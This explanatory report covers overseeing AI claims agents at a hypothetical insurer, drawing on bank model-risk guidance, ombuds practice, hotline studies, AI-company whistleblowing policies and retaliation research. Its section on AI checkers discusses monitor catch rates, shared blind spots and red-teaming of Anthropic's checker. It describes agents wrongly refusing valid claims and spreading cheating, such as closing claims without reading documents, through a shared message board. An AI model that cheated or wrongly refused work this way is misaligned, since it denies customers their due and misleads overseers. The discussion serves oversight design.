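Bank regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for years, because banks rely on mathematical models that few people in the bank understand. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks they needed "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. If any is missing, the challenge fails. A skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on the model has a reason to go easy on it. An independent reviewer who can't follow the mathematics will miss the model's flaws, and managers can ignore a reviewer who has no standing.

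The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, but now defines it as requiring expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The new definition omits incentives, though the guidance still treats misaligned incentives between model developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. The guidance also treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewer's place in the organisation.

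A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Other documents partly fill the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, announced in April that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. The OCC has also published a framework for its examiners on advanced AI, including agents, with sections on human control, independent challenge and internal audit. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group released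 its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. None of this binds an insurer, but the 2011 formula is a useful test for any oversight office. Pay, appointment and authority address incentives and influence, but competence still has to be addressed.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that the insurer should look first for people who know claims. At least one reviewer should be an experienced handler who can tell when a refusal is wrong. The office also needs an engineer who can find out why the agent refused the claim, and someone who knows enough statistics to draw the samples.

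These skills fade without practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. The paper recommends rotating overseers, training them to notice fatigue and keeping up their skill in the underlying work. It draws largely on older forms of automation and early studies of AI, so nobody knows how quickly a claims reviewer would lose their skill.

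The insurer could have each reviewer spend one day a fortnight deciding claims from the raw files, without seeing what the agents had decided. This would keep the reviewers in practice. It would also give the office independent decisions to compare with the agents', since people tend to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

### Using AI to check AI

An AI checker can read all 100,000 actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success rate did not change with the length of the session. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check let through, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943.

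A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a checker that blocked everything would catch 100% of faults. Suppose ten of the insurer's 100,000 daily actions are faulty, and a checker flags nine of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms a day and find one real fault in about every 110 alerts, and such monotonous work dulls attention. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one alert in 12 is real, and five reviewers could investigate every alert properly.

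The insurer also has to decide whose checker to buy. Its agents' vendor may well offer one, and it will probably be the easiest to install, but a checker built on the same model may miss the same faults as the agents. If it too treats a blurred photograph as a missing one, it will miss all ten refusals caused by blurred photographs that day, and any others like them every day after. If the checker missed each fault independently with a probability of 11%, the chance of its missing all ten would be practically zero (0.11^10), but these ten refusals share a single cause. The Federal Reserve's new guidance recommends that banks consider this kind of shared weakness across their ordinary models, and the reasoning applies equally to agents.

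Buying both the agents and the checker from one vendor also creates a commercial dependence. The vendor can update both in the same week, leaving the insurer with no stable point of comparison. It also has little to gain from selling a checker that keeps flagging its own agents. A second vendor's checker reduces these problems but may still share some of the agents' blind spots, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. Simple rules that use no AI, such as comparing each payment with the policy limit, also help because they fail in different ways.

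Outside testing can improve a vendor's checker. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to attack its automatic checker, and the changes Anthropic made in response cut the share of test attacks the checker missed from 12% to 7%. The insurer could ask for results like these before it signs, and then try the checker on faults its own reviewers have found.

Agents that share a channel may also pass bad habits to each other. Singh notes that the message board at OpenAI let agents use discoveries from one task in others. At the insurer, agents might spread a form of cheating, such as closing claims without reading the documents. In an invented example, an agent has a 40% chance of cheating if it exchanges messages with one that cheats, and a 2% chance otherwise.

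At those rates, ten agents in contact with a cheat would include four other cheats on average, while ten agents elsewhere would usually include none. When a reviewer catches an agent cheating, the office should therefore look next at the agents that exchange messages or files with it. Restarting only that agent could leave others cheating. It also seems wise to keep an AI checker out of any channel the agents share.

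### Money recovered

A board that funds an oversight office will want to know whether it works, and the easiest measure to understand is financial return. In *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, Hudak and Wallack (2016) divided the money each US inspector general's office brought in through audits and investigations by the office's budget. From 2004 to 2014, the average return per dollar spent was $39.80 at the Social Security Administration's office, $1.60 at the Justice Department's and $0.80 at the Department of Homeland Security's.

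The ratio alone doesn't show whether an office is weak or does work whose value can't be measured in money, so it doesn't show that the Social Security office was 50 times as good as the one at Homeland Security. Social Security pays out vast sums in benefits, so mistakes there leave a lot of money to recover. The Justice Department's inspector general spent years on matters such as the detention of witnesses, and even an excellent report on that recovers nothing. The figure for Homeland Security may partly reflect real trouble, because Senate investigators found that an acting head of the office had edited or delayed reports to accommodate officials.

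Hudak and Wallack acknowledge other weaknesses in the ratio. Some offices report money recovered, while others report only what managers agreed to or what auditors recommended. An investigation may cost money in one year and bring it in three years later. The ratio also leaves out deterrence, so an office that deterred all wrongdoing would score zero. Hudak and Wallack found lower returns in agencies with more political appointees and suspect that appointees obstruct the offices, but those agencies may also have less money to recover.

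At the insurer, a financial target would penalize the office for finding valid claims that the agents refused. The office can recover money when it finds an overpaid claim, but when it finds a wrongful refusal, the insurer must pay the claim. At $3,000 a claim, the 45 wrongful refusals would count as a loss of $135,000, although they are the office's most important finding.

### Testing the office itself

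*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to describe agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can begin unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. A year without visible failures is therefore poor evidence that an oversight office works. The board needs tests that can reveal a failure before customers or the press discover it.

Peer review is good at exposing careless work, such as a finding that rests on six claims, but it reveals little about investigations the office never opened, because they leave no file to review.

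A back-check, like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, can show what the office missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults in a batch of claims. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen that list, finds 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. If that rate holds for the whole batch, it contains about 50 faults (30/0.6). Together the reviewers found 38, so they both missed about 12. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both overlook the same difficult cases, their lists overlap too much and the true total is higher. A checker from the agents' own vendor makes a poor second reviewer for the same reason.

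The most direct test is to plant faults, as in experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues. An outside reviewer could copy a correctly refused claim, change the copy so that the refusal cites the wrong clause, and slip it into the day's checks without touching the customer's real file. If the insurer's reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults in a quarter, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Someone outside the office should design the faults, because easy ones would inflate the catch rate. The faults should also be rare, because reviewers who meet one every hour will stay more alert than they would in ordinary work.

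Planted faults can also help reviewers improve. Participants in the programming experiment saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but showing reviewers what they missed takes very little effort.

Planted faults show whether an overseer can spot errors, but nobody minds hearing about a planted error. The same overseer might still bury a real one that would embarrass the claims director. To test for that, the committee's outside reviewer could pick ten real findings and trace each from the overseer's first note to the version the committee received. If "wrongly refused" regularly becomes "opportunity for improvement" along the way, the office is softening its findings, a problem that the catch rate for planted faults would not reveal.

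### When more reported problems are good news

The number of problems an office reports depends on how many exist and what share of them it finds. The insurer's figures might look like this after a year of better sampling and training.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the agents made | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Share the office found | 5% | 15% |
| Faults the office reported | 500 | 900 |

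The board sees only the last row, which shows an 80% rise in reports, even though the agents made 40% fewer faults. It can estimate the other rows if it knows how much the office checked and what share of planted faults the reviewers caught. An office that checked a random 25% of actions and caught 60% of planted faults would find about 15% of all faults, so 900 reports suggest a total of about 6,000 faults. If reports rise while checking and the catch rate stay the same, the agents are probably getting worse. A fall in reports is equally ambiguous, and boards are less likely to question it because it looks like success.

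### How an office becomes a formality

An office that prevents trouble has little to show for its work. *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes interviews with 40 ethics and compliance officers by Niki den Nieuwenboer of the University of Kansas and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University. The officers said they struggled to get colleagues to accept their role as legitimate. Den Nieuwenboer says business leaders commonly assume that they "don't hire crooks" and so have little to worry about. She adds that when an ethics officer does a really good job, nothing happens, which makes spending on the role hard to justify.

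Many officers responded by trying to fit in. Some avoided the word "ethics", which they called the "e-word", and spoke of integrity or business principles instead. Some justified their budgets by counting the staff they had trained or the calls to the ethics hotline, but den Nieuwenboer notes that more calls could mean either a better programme or more misconduct. These tactics are understandable, and interviews can't show that the officers who used them caught less wrongdoing.

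Still, such tactics could weaken an office's oversight. To defend its budget, the office may report figures that are certain to look good, and spend more and more of its time producing them. Managers come to like it because it is quick and causes no trouble. An overseer who reports an awkward finding then risks the goodwill that the office has spent years earning. The insurer's office could truthfully report that it had checked 180,000 actions in a quarter, answered every request within a day and trained all the claims handlers, even if its reviewers recognised only one fault in twenty.

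The committee can make this less likely by asking for the catch rate on planted faults before it looks at any count of activity. Each quarter, it could also ask which finding managers resisted most and what happened to it. If the office can't name one for a whole year, the claims department may be unusually willing to accept findings, but more likely the overseers have stopped looking for problems the department doesn't want to hear about.

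## Ombuds offices and confidential reporting channels

Claims handlers at the insurer noticed the wrongful refusals before any overseer did, but nobody took the matter further after a colleague closed their two tickets. Persisting would have been somewhat risky, because the handlers work for the claims director. A firm can offer people in this position an ombuds, who hears them in confidence, and a hotline, which passes reports to people who can investigate. Staff who confuse the two may think they have reported a fault when they have only told the ombuds.

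### A visit to the ombuds

Suppose one of the handlers goes to see the ombuds. Nobody can order either side of a dispute to attend. In *Survey Results on Creating Academic Ombuds Offices*, Van Hoose (2021) quotes Deidre Acker, the ombuds at the University of California, Merced, who says that people usually want to tell their story first. Acker then goes through their options, which range from doing nothing to filing a formal grievance. The handler could talk to the colleague who closed the tickets, ask the ombuds to mediate, send a detailed anonymous letter or make a formal report. The ombuds explains how each option works and leaves the decision to the handler.

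Some visitors are too frightened to use any of these options. For them, *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful* (Rowe, 2023) recommends raising the issue without naming anyone. The ombuds might suggest that every department check how it closes duplicate tickets, which would uncover the two tickets without pointing to the handler. Visitors often agree to let the ombuds share some information. In a survey described by MIT Sloan, three-quarters of ombuds said they had received such permission. Acker shreds all the records when a case ends.

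### Four standards that depend on each other

The International Ombuds Association sets four standards of practice. Independence means the ombuds reports to the highest possible authority and holds no other post that could compromise the role. Impartiality means favouring no person or outcome, though an ombuds may press for a fair process. Confidentiality means the ombuds reveals what a visitor to the office said only if the visitor agrees and the ombuds thinks it wise. The exceptions are an imminent risk of serious harm and the few disclosures the law requires, such as reports of child abuse. Informality means the ombuds makes no management decisions and takes no part in formal proceedings.

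An ombuds therefore can't formally investigate the refusals, order the claims director to pay a customer or receive official notice on the firm's behalf. Courts may treat an organisation as knowing about a complaint once somebody tells a person with the authority and duty to respond. An ombuds has no such authority, so a conversation with one generally doesn't oblige the firm to act, although the law varies from place to place.

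Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, argue that each standard depends on the other three, and that the model will probably fail if a firm adopts only some of them. An ombuds who made formal decisions would have to keep case records, which people would constantly ask to see, and this would weaken confidentiality. One who reported to the compliance office would face pressure to keep records too. An ombuds who took sides would soon be acting for visitors, and one who revealed names would no longer seem impartial.

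This argument draws on practice and doesn't compare offices that keep all four standards with offices that drop one. It is most convincing about confidentiality and informality, because nobody can demand records that were never kept. It also shows why the insurer's overseers can't serve as its ombuds, since they investigate, keep records and pause agents. Rowe and MacAllister warn that some compliance officers are called "ombudsman" but serve as a formal reporting channel, so a handler should ask which kind the firm has before saying anything else.

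### How good is the evidence for ombuds?

Ombuds and their supporters write much of the research on ombuds. Escalante and Rowe (2026), in *Identifying, Collecting, Assessing and Communicating Information About Organizational Ombuds Value and Effectiveness*, list dozens of works, many of them practice guides, annual reports and surveys of practitioners. They summarise a 2016 essay in which Howard Gadlin warns against claiming too much, because it is hard to credit an ombuds alone with a change in a whole system. They also describe a 2024 evaluation by Canada's justice department, which found little hard data on its own ombuds office but still concluded that informal resolution saved money. Escalante and Rowe disclose that AI wrote some of their summaries, so these descriptions call for some caution.

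Van Hoose's survey shows how weak the numbers can be. Van Hoose invited 406 academic ombuds to take part and asked them for "convincing reasons" to fund an ombuds office. The 76 who responded were therefore arguing for the kind of office they work in. One respondent calculated that conflict costs an organisation with 500 employees $313,200 a year, assuming each employee loses 2.9 hours a month at $18 an hour. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many of those hours an ombuds would save.

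*How to Collect and Communicate Operationally Useful Data* (Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI search found no methodologically sound comparison of what a case costs when handled by an ombuds, human resources or a lawyer. Rowe and colleagues believe that informal resolution is cheaper on average, and they may well be right. But people with milder problems may also be more willing to settle informally, so an ombuds could look cheaper even if the office made no difference to the cost of any case.

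The main financial argument for ombuds offices is that they may prevent rare disasters. Rowe, Hedeen and Schneider (2020), in *Thinking about the Most Serious Cases Reported by Organizational Ombuds*, suggest that handling one high-risk case well may pay for the whole office. This is hard to test because such cases are rare and, as Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing—and Possibly Keeping Data or Private Notes about—the Most Serious Cases*, the profession has no agreed definition of a "most serious case". Suppose an office costs $300,000 a year and has a one in ten chance each year of preventing a $5 million loss. It prevents an average of $500,000 in losses a year, but there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that it prevents no such loss in ten years. Confidentiality may also stop an office from disclosing a loss it did prevent.

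Institutions without an ombuds office should be available for comparison, since Van Hoose reports that fewer than 10% of US colleges and universities have one. But one of her respondents worked with a university that had created its confidential channel after a series of public scandals. If others do the same, institutions with an ombuds will look more troubled than those without. A board that pays for an ombuds is relying mostly on the plausible idea that some frightened people will talk only to an ombuds.

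### What hotlines do with a report

Companies keep records of hotline reports, so researchers know more about hotlines than about ombuds offices. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US listed companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms. About 55% concerned human resources matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

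In an earlier version of the study, described in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. If the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, firms with more reports should have faced more lawsuits.

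This suggests that a rise in reports may be good news, but it doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A firm that treats its staff well may get more reports and fewer lawsuits for the same reason. In the earlier version, firms with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which makes that explanation quite plausible. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, and the researchers could not read what employees had written.

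Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 firms by sending them four invented inquiries about bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. One firm in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong page. Most firms responded promptly, but about 10% did not.

The working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes one "anonymous" hotline that accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. At another firm, an employee used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who could influence the firm's future zoning decisions wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most firms asked for more information, but 46 answered outright, split almost evenly between yes and no. Soltes stopped after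 each firm's response, so the test didn't measure how well firms investigate. It also covered only large and medium-sized listed companies, which probably have better hotlines than most.

A firm can answer reports promptly and still fail to investigate them. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, who found more than seven hotline calls that could have exposed a theft scheme. The calls went back two years, and nobody had investigated them properly. The scheme cost over $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. The insurer's two closed tickets are a smaller example of the same failure.

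The committee's outside reviewer could repeat Soltes's test at the insurer twice a year. The reviewer would send the hotline an invented report about an agent, then record how long a reply took, whether it made sense and whether anybody tried to identify the sender.

### Where to take a concern about an agent

The right channel depends on how urgent the problem is and whether the person is afraid.

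| What someone at the insurer notices | Where to go first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is sending payments to the wrong accounts | Overseer on duty | The overseer can pause it |
| Some refusals look wrong | Shared log | Overseers can look for similar cases |
| A manager says to ignore a fault or delete its record | Hotline or the committee's chair | The firm needs official notice and an investigation |
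| A reviewer feels pressed to pass files but has had no clear order | Ombuds | The reviewer can work out whether the cause is workload or misconduct |
| A handler wants to report a fault but fears the claims director | Ombuds, then a formal channel | The handler can learn the options before anyone else knows |

An order to ignore a fault is more serious than the fault alone because it turns a technical problem into a possible cover-up. An ombuds can help the person who received the order prepare a report, but can't deal with the order itself. The ombuds should also explain early that legal protection may depend on who receives the report.

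Delay does more harm in cases involving AI agents than in most workplace disputes. Visiting the ombuds does not start any of the insurer's deadlines, and the agents keep wrongly refusing one or two customers a day while the handler decides what to do. If the handler waits months, the insurer may also have deleted the transcripts. The ombuds could therefore offer, at the first meeting, to tell the overseers only which type of claim to check.

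If the visitor refuses, the ombuds normally has to stay silent unless there is an imminent risk of serious harm. An agent that sends patients the wrong dose of a medicine probably poses such a risk, while a wrongly refused claim for water damage probably doesn't. The ombuds alone makes that judgement, so a firm should discuss a few hypothetical cases with its ombuds in advance.

Confidential channels do little for warnings that people are not afraid to give. At OpenAI in May 2026, a team noticed its agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how important this was. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the team was afraid to speak. A shared log that overseers search is a better remedy for this kind of failure than an anonymous phone line.

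### Telling the board without naming anyone

Ombuds often see problems that could affect other people. In *The Organizational Ombudsman*, a practising ombuds estimates that only about 20% of cases could be settled between the people involved without any wider change. That is one person's judgement of their own work, but it suggests that a board would miss many of these problems if it heard only about formal complaints.

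Counts are the simplest way to report a pattern of concerns. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Ombuds Annual Report 2020* sorts 1,252 concerns into standard categories and shows that 53% were about relationships with supervisors or the people they supervise. Totals that large don't identify anyone. The usual categories may be too broad for concerns about agents, though. *List of Ombuds Issues* (Rowe, Hedeen and colleagues, 2026) includes "AI disruptions" beside layoffs and reorganisations, which suits people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The insurer's ombuds could add a category for people told to ignore an agent's mistake, and another for reviewers under pressure to approve its work.

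Reports from small groups are more likely to reveal who spoke up. Suppose only three engineers can change the agents' instructions. If the ombuds tells the committee that an engineer objected to a change, the claims director knows it was one of three people and may remember which of them complained. The ombuds could wait until at least five people have raised the same topic, or group the engineers with other technical staff. But waiting could keep the committee from hearing a serious warning that only one person can give.

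A generic request avoids this. The ombuds could suggest that the committee ask every department for all changes to its agents' instructions since January. The claims department's list would include the March change about photographs, which the overseers could then investigate. Since every department gets the same request, it doesn't reveal that anyone in claims has spoken.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise their staff

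By December 2025, only two of six major AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published their internal reporting policies, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). OpenAI has since revised its policy. The Initiative is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies and campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

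| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | For misconduct, a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal and others; for safety concerns that need escalation, Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes, through a NAVEX system |
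| Complaints about a senior leader | No separate route | Complaints about the officer go to the company's president |
| Follow-up | For misconduct, acknowledgement within 2 business days as a target and an update within 30 days | Monitoring of the policy, with internal and external reviews |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles the risks of its most capable models. Other misconduct falls under policies that the company had not published. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an awkward choice to receive reports because, as Stelling and colleagues found, the same person approves decisions to train and release models. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy may therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. Being able to report to the president helps, but the president is also an executive with an interest in releases. AIWI credits Anthropic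 with being the first such company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, though AIWI has no details of what the company measures.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets different procedures for misconduct and safety concerns. Staff investigate alleged misconduct by gathering documents and interviewing people. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy states that this is "not considered a formal investigation".

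The difference is understandable because researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, and Compliance can't settle every technical argument. But an employee who thinks a release is reckless may hear only that the right people had all the facts and decided to go ahead. A similar policy at the insurer could let Compliance close the handlers' complaint after confirming that the claims director knew about the blurred photographs.

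AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive among leading AI companies and finds that it significantly or partly addresses 8 of 13 recommendations. Among other things, the policy still lacks an appeal, a separate process for senior leaders, and regular reports to the board on how people use the system. AIWI says California's law on frontier AI requires a separate process for senior leaders, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and monthly updates to the person who reported. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

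Compliance's independence also remains unclear. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Giving Compliance the central role helps only if it doesn't answer to the general counsel.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave every company it assessed a zero for explicitly protecting employees who receive or investigate reports. OpenAI's later, revised policy forbids retaliation for "participating in an investigation". That could cover investigators as well as witnesses, but a firm that wants to protect its overseers should mention them explicitly in its policy.

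OpenAI's policy doesn't list an ombuds among its channels. AIWI offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help an employee decide whether a concern is serious, but an outside expert can't mediate inside the company or tell its board about a pattern of concerns.

### Ombudsbots

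An ombudsbot is a chatbot that does part of an ombuds's work. In their article on data, Rowe and colleagues argue that human ombuds are still better at empathy, judgement and building relationships. They also think people are better at noticing a change of tone or an unwritten rule, and at making visitors feel respected and free to choose.

The article may be right, but it presents no test in which visitors used both a person and a bot. One of its main sources studies tasks across US occupations, and another studies how people understand language. It was also written to help ombuds demonstrate their value. Some visitors might well prefer a machine, particularly late at night or if they are ashamed of something they did.

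A stronger objection is that a chatbot may not meet all four standards. It normally leaves a transcript on somebody's server, which is the kind of record that Acker shreds. If the insurer's managers, its vendor or a court can read the transcript, the visitor has little confidentiality. Independence is doubtful too, because the insurer might buy its ombudsbot from the company that supplies its claims agents, and a handler would then be complaining about a model to the same model.

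AI mistakes could also hurt visitors. When Escalante and Rowe used AI to compile their bibliography, it invented some articles and miscited dozens of others. They could check its work, but if AI gives a frightened employee a reporting deadline that doesn't exist, the employee may act on it.

The insurer could still safely offer a bot that only explains the reporting channels and quotes the relevant rule word for word, provided it requires no login and stores nothing. If a handler starts to describe what happened, the bot should stop the conversation and give the ombuds's phone number.

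## Retaliation against overseers and those who speak to them

The overseer who found the 45 wrongly refused customers learned the cause from one of the claims department's engineers. Under the rules proposed so far, the director can't dismiss the overseer or write their appraisal. But the director can move the weekly meeting about changes to the agents without telling the overseer, and the executive who supervises the oversight office can delay hiring a sixth reviewer. The engineer is far more exposed to retaliation, because the director writes the engineer's appraisal, assigns projects and decides who loses their job when the department cuts staff.

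Nearly every form of retaliation comes with an innocent explanation, which is sometimes true.

| Step | Usual explanation | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The department has to save money | The same post reappears under another title |
| Transfer | Another team needs the person's skills | The person leaves an investigation unfinished |
| Poor appraisal | The person's work got worse | The rating fell after a report, but the work didn't change |
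| Exclusion from meetings | The meeting had grown too large | Everyone else of that rank still attends |
| Loss of budget | Every department took a cut | The oversight office lost much more than the others |

### How common it is

In 2023, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, surveyed 2,845 employees of American for-profit companies. Its report, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), found that 46% had seen misconduct in their workplace, and 64% of those had reported it. Of the people who reported it, 49% (roughly 410 of 840) said they faced retaliation.

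Most of what they described would leave little trace in a personnel file. The most common forms were being ignored by colleagues (25%) or by a supervisor (24%), unpleasant assignments (24%), verbal abuse from colleagues (23%) and exclusion from decisions or activities by a supervisor (21%). Much of this came from colleagues, so a rule that restrains only managers would not cover it.

Surveys elsewhere give similar figures. In the Institute of Business Ethics' 2024 survey of 12,000 people in 16 countries, 46% of those who had raised concerns described personal disadvantage or retaliation, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*. Jaeger reports the same figure for ECI's global surveys of 2020 and 2023. The institute's figure for Britain was 29%, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees 'fear retaliation' as workplace bullying and sexual harassment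 goes unreported*. The British sample had 753 people, though, and only a fraction of them had raised a concern.

These numbers measure what people believe happened to them. Someone whose colleagues stop chatting with them may be facing punishment, or the colleagues may just feel awkward. The American figure also varies widely. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put it at 44%, up from 22% in 2013, and ECI's later report gives 66% for 2020, before it fell to 49%. Managers probably didn't change their behaviour that much in ten years, so differences in the samples or in how people understood the question may explain part of the variation.

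Employers' own investigators confirm far fewer complaints. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Investigators substantiated 16% of the retaliation complaints, compared with a median of 44% for reports of all kinds. Some complaints are surely mistaken, but investigators also have to work out why a manager did something, and managers can nearly always offer another reason. Investigators also usually work for the accused employer. The true rate of retaliation could therefore be well above the rate firms confirm, while still being well below the rate employees perceive.

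ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) found that 59% of those who reported misconduct faced retaliation in workplaces where managers strongly discouraged speaking up, against 22% where managers hardly discouraged it. The comparison is partly circular, because ECI counted tolerating retaliation as one of the signs of a discouraging manager. A more useful result from its American survey is that retaliation was 34% lower where employers disciplined people for proven violations.

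Rank offers less protection from retaliation than one might expect. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, four in ten board members said they had experienced or witnessed retaliation over a report, compared with 16% of employees. The figure may be higher for directors because they hear about more cases. Still, directors also feel pressure to keep quiet, which matters for firms that rely on non-executive directors to protect their overseers.

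### What happened to people who exposed fraud

In a 2010 article, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had revealed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They looked closely at 27 cases in which an employee had done so. The employee hid their identity in 37% of these cases. Of the remaining 17 or so employees, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

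That is about 14 people. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which the whistleblowers "alleged" these outcomes, while the later version states them as a finding. The cases are also unusual because each fraud was large and became public, so the data exclude any case in which a company quietly thanked an employee and corrected its accounts. Of the cases with a named employee, 29% involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal, and the economists couldn't tell whether the company had fired the employee for speaking or the employee had spoken because of the firing.

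Selection can also hide harm. The economists point out that people who speak up presumably expect to gain more than they lose, so those who stayed silent may have had even more to fear. The 82% is therefore good evidence that exposing a major fraud can end a career, but it doesn't measure the risk to an overseer who sends a routine finding to a committee.

Their figures on outside auditors, whose position is closer to an overseer's, include a comparison group. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose clients' fraud was exposed by someone else. The whistleblowing auditors didn't clearly win more new clients. There were only about 16 of them, but the gap in client losses is large, and the client ended the relationship in nine cases out of ten.

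Some employees reported fraud because they stood to gain money. US law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and three employees in the study received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, and 14% in industries where they aren't. No insurer will pay its overseers on that scale, so reducing the harm they suffer for reporting is more realistic.

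### When finding problems is the job

Whistleblower law is mostly designed for people who step outside their normal work to raise an alarm. Overseers raise alarms as part of their job, and some American courts have held that such reports aren't protected. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. Some courts have applied similar reasoning to private firms. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director warned her company that it might be breaking the law on overtime pay, and the company fired her. The appeals court held that the law did not protect her because she had only been doing her job and had not taken a position against the company.

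These rulings address a real difficulty, since a firm could hardly dismiss an incompetent auditor if every critical memo protected its writer. But the rule removes protection from the people most likely to find a problem, and it gives overseers a reason to turn a finding into a personal quarrel. Other authorities have rejected the rule. In 2010 the US Labor Department's review board held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of fraud at listed companies, protects people whose job is to make such reports. California's general whistleblower law explicitly protects employees who report violations as part of their job.

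Overseers who report only inside the firm also risk going without the Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower protections, which include double back pay and a direct route to federal court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that these protections apply only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president, had told only senior managers about suspected violations before the company fired him. An overseer who follows the insurer's escalation path would likewise be unprotected by Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover internal reports, but the employee must normally complain to the Labor Department within 180 days.

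The SEC's reward programme makes this worse. Compliance and audit staff can generally claim a reward only if they have waited 120 days after raising the matter internally, with exceptions for urgent cases. During that wait, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect someone who has told only the firm.

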